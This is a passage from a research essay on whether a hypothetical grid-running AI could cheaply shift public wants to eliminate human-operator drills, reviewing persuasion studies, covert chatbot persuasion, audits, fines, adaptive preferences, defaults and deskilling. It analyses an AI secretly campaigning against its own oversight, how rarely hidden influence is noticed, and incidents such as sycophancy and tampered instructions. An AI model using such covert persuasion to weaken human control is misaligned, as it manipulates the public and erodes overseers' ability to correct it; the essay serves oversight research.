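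More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. In the later experiments, the number of false claims participants heard had almost no bearing on whether they thought their partner had lied.

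### How long does it last?

The 85% loss in the break-even formula comes from a follow-up in September 2026, when 2,782 participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' three policy experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

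The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave.

How much of the effect seems to fade also depends on what researchers ask. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment on college fees for immigrants, roughly 60% of the rise in the share of people supporting the policy had disappeared after five weeks, compared with only 43% of the rise on a scale that averaged three related questions. Some people presumably went from support back to indifference but still liked the policy more than they had before the experiment.

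Changes to people's beliefs about facts may last longer than changes to their opinions on policy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their theory with a chatbot that answered their particular evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. One explanation is that people don't easily forget why their evidence was wrong, whereas anything else they hear about a policy can change their opinion of it again. The grid AI might therefore do better to dispute a specific belief, such as that human operators prevented the last big blackout, than to argue that the drills are bad value.

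Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose 39% of an effect survives the first month and it then shrinks at a steady rate to 14% by the tenth, which roughly fits the follow-ups in the two British studies. An AI that talked to people once a month for a year would move them by about 46 points if each conversation added its full 12.9 points to what remained of the earlier ones. If each conversation only restored what had faded, the AI would never move them more than 12.9 points. The first figure is surely too high, since someone who has heard the case eleven times will learn little from hearing it again. The twelve conversations cost the same in either case, so the price of a lasting change could vary more than threefold depending on this question alone.

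### Getting people to listen

Chen and colleagues found people to talk to their chatbot in three ways, and the $74 used earlier as the price of persuading one voter comes from the first. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations. They then offered $1 to anyone who would talk, which lowered the cost of each conversation. Finally, they priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

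For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading people with YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Campaign staff put the price at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view. In the experiment, a video of a human advocate had worked as well as the chatbot, but participants had to watch it attentively. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life and used the lowest answer, 1%.

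| Method | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a survey website | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

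The last row is an added calculation. The median expert thought 14% of the effect would survive, and on that assumption advertising is far cheaper than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's effect in this way, although they noticed that people who came through Meta engaged with it less than the paid participants had. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect survived too, its price would rise from $74 to about $526.

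Some of the assumptions favour advertising. The 5 points came from a three-minute video, while most campaign advertisements last 30 to 60 seconds. But $50 is much more than Google's own figure of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. The finding that AI persuades more cheaply therefore depends on comparing a pessimistic estimate for advertisements with an optimistic one for chatbots.

In the earlier grid example, 20 years of changing people's wants would cost about $142 billion at $526 per person, far more than the $40 billion for upkeep. If the AI could buy advertisements at $7 per person persuaded, the total would be about $2 billion. Neither figure can be right for a whole country. If each advertisement shifts 0.7 points, the AI would have to show everyone more than 40 of them, with no loss of effect, to shift 30% of people.

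A persuasion campaign may run out of people willing to talk to a chatbot before it runs out of money. Chen and colleagues' paid offer reached 8,253 people on Meta, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. They calculate that showing the offer to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used a chatbot to text voters, of whom only 1.7% replied.

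With that response rate, the grid AI would have 850,000 conversations in a country of 50 million. If these had an average lasting effect of 5 percentage points, it would win over about 42,500 people, far fewer than the 15 million the earlier example required. That could decide a very close referendum, but the change would be hard to detect in a national poll.

Tadepalli thinks that AI persuasion has had little effect outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is a weak test of AI persuasion because AI-generated advertisements are still advertisements, and a shift of half a point would be undetectable among the other influences on the vote. The low response to the chatbot texts is better evidence for Tadepalli's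 view. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

### Why people resist

The simplest way to resist a message is to ignore it, which takes no effort. People who do listen can resist by thinking of counter-arguments. They may also dislike being pushed and hold their view more firmly, a reaction psychologists call *reactance*. And they may have already committed themselves to a view by joining a party or telling their friends what they think.

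Political campaigns face all of these obstacles. In 2018, Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers behind the $74 estimate, and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Some campaigns persuaded people months ahead, but the effect had disappeared by election day.

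A vote on grid drills might be easier to influence than a general election, because most voters would have no party label to guide them and no settled opinion. That could change quickly if one party backed the human operators. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which likely Trump voters talked for about six minutes to an AI that favoured Kamala Harris. They moved 3.9 points towards her, much less than people typically move on a policy. The studies differ in other ways, but prior commitment probably explains part of the gap.

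The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more generally in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. In his account, they compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. On this view, most propaganda fails, and people change their minds mainly when they hear good arguments from someone they have reason to trust.

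Some of these defences seem weaker against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to a person argued back, using more words such as "but" and "however" and giving more reasons for their own position. Arguing also strengthens people's opinions, because each reply makes them look for another reason to hold them.

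Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less, apparently because they didn't think they could change its mind. They argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them it could be persuaded or when they had the explicit goal of persuading it. A country could cheaply give people a reason to argue by requiring the grid AI to record customers' objections and answer them in public.

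It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a chatbot that called itself human was as persuasive as one that said it was an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may also argue less with an AI because its long, rapid messages leave them little time to think of objections.

Reactance has less direct evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* notes that people sometimes "double down" when they meet accurate information that contradicts their views. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of newer models, people changed their minds less in conversations where the chatbot challenged or rebutted them. But the chatbot may have argued more with these people because they were already resisting.

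People also differ in how easily an AI can move them. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that more susceptible people trusted AI more, were more agreeable and extraverted, and enjoyed thinking more. The link with enjoying thinking is a little surprising, but it makes sense if AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot to think about.

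### Can an AI make people believe false things?

If people respond only to good arguments, an AI should find it hard to persuade them of something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

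In the first experiment, the model arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and the model arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants thought the model promoting the theory gave stronger arguments. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. Among the newer models in the fourth experiment, three raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief.

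This weakens Mercier's case but doesn't refute it. The participants had chosen theories they already found half-credible, and they couldn't check the model's evidence during the conversation. Fewer people made very large changes in the false direction. In the first experiment, 7% moved 40 points or more towards a theory, while 16% moved that far away from one.

A second conversation, in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims, lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people more sceptical than at the start. But this correction came immediately, and the researchers told participants that the first model had misled them. If the grid AI spread a false figure about human operators, a newspaper might need weeks to find the error, and many people who had heard the figure would never read the correction.

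Requiring the AI to tell the truth would reduce its power to mislead people but not eliminate it. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. The remaining effect came partly from true statements that the model arranged to give a false impression. A grid AI under the same rule could describe every blackout that human operators had caused and leave out the ones they had prevented.

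People who trusted AI were easier to move in either direction, but people who used it often were harder to move. The researchers found no reliable link between how easily people were moved and their age, religion or political views. Frequent users may be wary because they have seen AI make mistakes. If so, a country that uses AI every day could become more resistant over time. It could also come to trust AI more, so it is hard to say whether the price of persuasion will rise or fall.

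### Attitudes and deeper wants

Most of these experiments measured opinions about a policy, a candidate or a factual claim. Someone may want human operators for a deeper reason, perhaps because she thinks a country should be able to run itself without a machine. A few minutes of conversation may not change what she wants, even if she rates the drills ten points lower afterwards.

Long-running surveys suggest that adults rarely change in such ways. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) tested whether people keep revising their views as they meet new information, or settle into lasting dispositions early in life and then only fluctuate around them. They used 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey asked the same Americans several times between 2006 and 2014.

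The results were mixed but were more consistent with settled dispositions. Most of the apparent change was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and in public behaviour and beliefs about prominent issues. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed looks similar, since people moved and then mostly drifted back. However, nobody in these surveys was talking to a persuasive AI every week, so the surveys show how stable people are under ordinary pressure, not how far a determined persuader could move them.

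The grid AI may not need to change anyone's values if it can change beliefs about how safe human operation is. The experiments show that an AI can shift beliefs of this kind, but in nearly all of them nobody argued against it. In a real debate about the drills, the engineers' union would argue the other side.

Changing what people think may also have little effect on what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on political action. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory, and found that three of the four newer models made people believe the theory more but hardly more willing to promote it in public. If the mandate measured demand by opinion polls, the grid AI could lower it with a good argument. If it counted petitions, the same argument might make little difference,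 because the people who sign petitions for human operators are probably the ones who care most and are hardest to persuade.

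## What does it cost an AI to hide its influence?

The people who care most about human operation would probably fight an open campaign against it, so the grid AI might prefer to campaign secretly. But covert influence can leave an AI worse off than open persuasion in two ways. To stay unnoticed, the AI has to argue less often and less forcefully, so it changes fewer minds. And if someone does notice, it may lose its audience or its job.

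### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The best evidence on the loss of persuasive power comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla published in November 2026. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

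The secret instructions told the chatbot to mention basic income only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation. The researchers expected nearly everyone in that group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics news story and some suggested questions about the economy. By the end, 60% of the group with the secretly instructed chatbot had come across the topic.

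The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Votes for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the hidden arguments and 21 with the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, and the 0.034 shift is only just distinguishable from zero.

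Velez and colleagues explain the gap by noting that people have to receive a message before they can accept it, and the hidden chatbot did poorly at both steps. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. Rarity can't fully explain the gap, though, because the effect on people who did receive a persuasive argument was still only about 0.068. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. The arguments may have been too short. The sentences about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

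Timing probably also exaggerates the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the hidden arguments were already weeks old when their effect was measured. If the open effect faded as quickly as in the British experiments, where about 40% remained after a month, it would fall to about 0.14. It would then be four times the hidden effect, rather than ten times as in the headline comparison.

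### Would the grid AI do better?

A smaller test on the same service suggests that hidden persuasion works better when the subject is certain to come up. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to about 0.10 after three weeks and was undetectable after nine.

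Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) also give reason for concern in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They ran a randomised experiment in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to resolve a conflict. When someone consults an AI about a decision, the AI already has an opportunity to influence it.

The grid AI would be somewhere in between. A customer who asks about a bill has already brought up electricity, but she wants to know why her bill went up and may not stay to hear about control rooms.

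Several features of the basic income experiment made hidden persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They also paid users to have at least ten conversations a week. Other features made persuasion harder. The instructions were deliberately restrained, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and users knew the study might expose them to persuasive information. The result covers only one issue and two current models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. A more capable model might be more persuasive under the same conditions.

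Hidden persuasion has the advantage that nobody has to agree to it. An open conversation moves each person about ten times as far, but it moves a whole population further only if more than about 9% of people are willing to have one. Only 1.7% of voters replied to the campaign chatbot in the 2026 midterms. So an AI that already has a large audience might move more people by hiding its aim, as long as it isn't caught.

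### Who would notice?

Users seem to notice hidden persuasion a little. In the basic income experiment, those with the hidden persuader rated the service as more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. A suspicion this faint would show up in a survey of thousands of people, but no single customer could prove anything from it.

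People may even like an AI that misleads them. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that participants reported more trust in AI after a model argued for a conspiracy theory than after one argued against it, so a grid AI with excellent customer ratings could still be misleading its customers.

The developer sees far more conversations than any user does, but can make the same mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

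The update did well in automatic tests before launch and in a trial with a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' reaction. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Although nobody had intended the flattery, the episode shows that a developer can overlook a change in how its model treats people when those people are pleased.

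OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its launch reviews and let behaviour problems block a launch. Developers have also tested how persuasive their models are. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's assessment of an earlier model, o1, for relying mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, which is rarely a good guide to how much the messages change minds. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, instead asked people for their views before and after they read an argument. Even Anthropic's better method measures how well a model persuades when asked to. A developer would need a different test to find out whether a model slants its answers to customers who only want help with a bill.

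Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and check whether its replies have become more political. For the grid, engineers could also compare the reliability reports with the operating records.

Auditors would need to check whether a model actively argues for a position, as well as whether it has political leanings. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's own position. When the same models talked without steering, the researchers detected no effect.

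### How many people would an audit need?

Checking the AI's answers can show that they are slanted, but only a survey of the public can show whether they have changed anyone's mind. The basic income experiment suggests how large that survey would have to be. With 2,566 people, it measured the effect of hidden persuasion with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance) of 0.018.

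Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034, using a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no influence. The shift then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, the calculation is:

- standard error needed: 0.034 ÷ 2.8 = 0.0121
- people needed: 2,566 × (0.018 ÷ 0.0121)² = about 5,600

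With only 2,566 people, the auditor would miss a shift of this size about half the time. The auditor would need about 50 people to detect an effect as large as the open conversation's, because a shift ten times as large takes roughly a hundredth as many people to detect.

The figure of 5,600 assumes that the auditor knows what the same people thought before the influence began. The researchers had up to six earlier measurements of each person's attitude, which removed much of the random variation. An auditor who could survey people only once would need about 27,000 people, split into two equal groups. At the $10 per person the researchers paid for their final survey, the payments would come to $56,000 for the smaller survey and $270,000 for the larger one, either of which is cheap for a country.

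Finding a comparison group that the AI has not influenced is harder. The researchers had one because they decided who got which chatbot. If one AI writes the reliability reports and answers the phones for a whole country, it reaches everyone. An auditor could compare public opinion before and after the AI took over, but could not separate the AI's influence from the effects of a bad winter or a change of government. A neighbouring country with human operators would be a poor comparison because its blackouts and newspapers would be different. Customers who had never spoken to the AI might have heard its claims from friends, so comparing them with customers who had spoken to it would understate the AI's influence.

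The country could have human staff answer calls from a few thousand randomly chosen customers, starting before the AI took over the phones. Comparing these customers' opinions with everyone else's would help show how the AI's calls affected opinion. The comparison would not show the effect of slanted reports, because both groups would read about those in the same newspapers.

### What happened when people noticed

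In May 2025, a badly hidden attempt at influence lasted about a day. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, and it replied about the same subject. She concluded that someone had written the answer into the system, because chatbot replies normally vary and these made nearly identical points.

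xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions and stop staff from changing them without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, reported. These reforms did not prevent further trouble. Two months later Grok praised Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline, according to PolitiFact.

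Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Their personas included a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Users learned of the experiment when the forum's moderators announced it, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

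The accounts were soon suspended, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The university initially argued that the findings were too important to suppress. Then Reddit, which said it had not known about the experiment, considered legal action, and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

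People were behind the influence in both cases, so we can't infer from either how an AI with its own reasons for secrecy would behave. We also can't estimate the chance of detection from these cases, because nobody can count the attempts that remain secret. They do show how much the loss after discovery can vary, since the Zurich researchers lost their study but Grok was back in use within days.

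### Public and legal penalties

People may object to a campaign's use of AI even when the campaign discloses it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read that a person would contact them and others that a chatbot would. On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot about 0.6 points less acceptable and the organisation behind it about half a point worse. They were also more inclined to avoid such campaigns in future. Separately, people responded less favourably when told that the campaign aimed to persuade them rather than inform them.

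Yet people were no less willing to talk to the chatbot than to a human campaigner. They were also judging an imaginary campaign that had told them what it was doing. They would presumably be angrier if they discovered a secret campaign, but the survey did not test that.

European law adds the risk of a fine. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, so it could cover an AI that picked up the behaviour in training. But the manipulation must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to,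 according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. If voters no longer wanted a control room, a court might struggle to find that losing it caused significant harm.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In the earlier break-even example, with a 5% chance of detection each year, the loss had to exceed about $31 billion before upkeep became cheaper. A 7% fine would reach that only for a company with turnover above $440 billion. The company would pay the fine, so it would deter the AI only if the AI's objective counts the company's money, or if the company responds by retraining or replacing the AI. Replacement could be a much stronger deterrent, as long as the country still has operators who can run the grid in the meantime.

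### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

Many proposals would require labels on AI-written messages, but labeling seems to do little to make the messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved readers by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the readers who saw a label believed it, but naming an AI rather than a human as the author made no significant difference to how far they moved. Disclosure seems to matter just as little in conversation. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot that called itself human still had no real advantage five weeks later, when the gap was 0.018 points on a five-point scale.

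A warning about motives works better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or users can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect.

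In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party before it tried to correct a mistaken belief about economics. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. People who read it wrote more, argued more, and were less willing to have such a conversation again. In this experiment, though, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and was defending the mainstream view among economists, so the warning helped people keep mistaken beliefs. If a country taught its citizens to distrust the grid AI, they might also ignore its accurate reports.

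A label saying that an AI wrote the reliability report would therefore probably make little difference. A note that the AI has less work to do if readers stop wanting human operators might make readers more careful, but it might not stop the AI from campaigning. If such a note halved the effect of the open conversation about basic income, about 0.18 standard deviations would remain, five times the effect of the hidden arguments. With customers who are willing to talk, the AI could do better by admitting its motive than by hiding it, and an auditor would then have no hidden motive to find.

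## Can an AI change what people want without persuading anyone?

An auditor would also find no hidden motive if the grid AI had never tried to influence anyone. If it ran the grid well for twenty years, answered questions about bills and never mentioned the drills, people might still stop wanting human operators because they had got used to managing without them. This possibility is the strongest reply to the evidence that persuasion fades, reaches few people and is risky to hide. If wants change as a by-product of ordinary service, the change takes the AI little or no extra effort, and there is no campaign for anyone to discover.

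People may give up wanting what they think they can't have, or settle into whatever the system does by default. They may lose the skill the alternative requires. They may also form opinions from what an AI selects for them to read or suggests they write.

### Wanting only what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, a want that has adjusted to what is available. Elster saw this as a political problem, because if people's wants adjust to their options, their contentment is a poor test of whether those options are good. People in a country that had lost its control rooms might still be content.

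Elster thought deliberate *character planning* was different. Someone who knows she will never be a concert pianist may set out to enjoy playing at home, and this seems to make her freer. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of this distinction in Elster's book and thinks none of them works. If the fox's change of mind is merely a causal process, so is the pianist's. If the problem is that the fox changed unconsciously, then hunger is suspect too, because few people decide to become hungry.

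According to the third version, in character planning, people's wants about their own wants shape their other wants. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient wants. If that want suppresses her reluctance, she hardly becomes freer. The example also counts against relying on meta-preferences to limit an AI's influence, since people who felt they ought to trust the grid AI might suppress their own doubts.

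Colburn answers that an adaptive preference has an explanation that the person can't be aware of while it operates. The fox could hardly keep thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. Colburn calls this covert influence, although nobody needs to have hidden anything, as someone does when a chatbot has secret instructions. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) argues instead that character planning leaves a person's preferences coherent and sour grapes does not. A voter who dismissed human grid operators but still insisted that pilots be able to fly without a computer might fail this test of coherence.

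Other philosophers defend adaptive preferences. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers are willing to disregard them completely. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to her options, and she may fully approve of the change on reflection. Some critics go further and argue that adaptation can't be what makes such a want bad. On this view, a public that no longer missed human operators might be sensible. The disagreement is hard to settle for the grid because people would have to judge the change by wants it had produced.

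None of these writers estimates how often people adapt in this way. The mechanism also requires people to believe the alternative is out of reach, and they have no reason to believe that about the grid AI's fallback if it visibly works every year. Sour grapes could therefore end a demand that was already declining, but probably couldn't start the decline. Elster also discussed *counteradaptive* preferences, where people want something more because they can't have it, so closing the last control room might make some voters want it back.

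### Defaults and habit

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Customers might reach the AI unless they ask for a human, and ministers might receive the AI's schedule unless they request another. Springer Nature Communities' *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing* argues that defaults and rankings can make people's behaviour predictable while they still feel free, since nobody has forced them or removed an option. The article offers no data, but it identifies a problem for any mandate that only counts options, because the count would stay the same even if everyone stopped using one of them.

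People also accept an AI's answer when it gives no argument. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They switched in about a third of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs. The experiment tested perception, though, and no participant had a stake in the answer.

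Social media gives some idea of how many people stay with a default. Among American users of X who took part in a 2023 experiment, 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were on the chronological one. These figures don't show how many stayed out of inertia, because many may have preferred the default.

A default first changes what people do, and may then change what they want. Franklin and colleagues argued that people often come to like what they do, so a customer who has dealt with the AI for ten years may end up preferring it. For the grid, this change in preference is an inference. Lawmakers could also use a default to protect the alternative, for example by scheduling a night of human operation every month unless parliament votes to cancel it.

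### Losing the skill

Operators who seldom run the grid by hand will probably get worse at it. The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence on the question.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after, covering 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers did not assign anyone at random, so a change in the season or the mix of patients may account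 for some of the fall.

A newer trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of such software. The table gives the share of the doctors' 5,013 colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
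|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with the software was too large to attribute to chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ from Poland's because the Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, a loss of skill may disappear once people work unaided again. But the Norwegian trial was small, and we estimate that its margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows for a fall of about five points.

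Grid operators may be worse off than either group. The doctors kept performing colonoscopies, while an operator whose only practice is an annual drill would spend the rest of the year watching the AI work. Neither study measured whether the doctors' wants had changed. A doctor who finds fewer growths on her own may well want the software more, but that is a guess.

Losing a skill can also be harmless. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this as a loss of power unless the person needed the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Losing the ability to control the grid manually is harder to dismiss, because manual control is the alternative that the law protects.

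### What people read

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2023 experiment on X. The researchers randomly assigned paid participants to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed, which selects and reorders posts, or the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Of these participants, 4,965 completed the final survey.

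Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they continue to follow after it is switched off. This kind of influence may therefore need to be repeated less often than an argument, because people keep exposing themselves to it.

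The effect is about a third of the immediate effect of the open conversation about basic income, and more than three times that of eight weeks of hidden arguments. The comparison is rough because the experiments measured different opinions. X did not have to give up anything to change users' opinions. Engagement also rose by 0.14 standard deviations among the users whose opinions shifted. This fits better than anything in the persuasion experiments with the idea that influence can be a by-product that requires no sacrifice.

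In the experiment, neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 American election. They tried five alternative rankings, most of them designed to reduce hostility between the parties. After up to six months, hostility had fallen by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale of warmth. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political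 violence. The extension didn't work on phones, which may have weakened the effect.

Stray and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that restored the chronological feed, reduced reshared posts or showed fewer like-minded sources. None of these changes affected political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues' result offers one explanation, at least for the chronological feed. Once an algorithm has changed whom people follow, switching it off may undo little of its effect.

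A grid AI chooses what to put at the top of a reliability report, even though it has no feed. If it ranked items by how many people read them, dramatic stories about human error might come first, even if the AI had no plan to discredit the operators.

### What people write

An AI can also shift people's opinions by helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Independent judges found that their posts leaned towards that side, and their answers in a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

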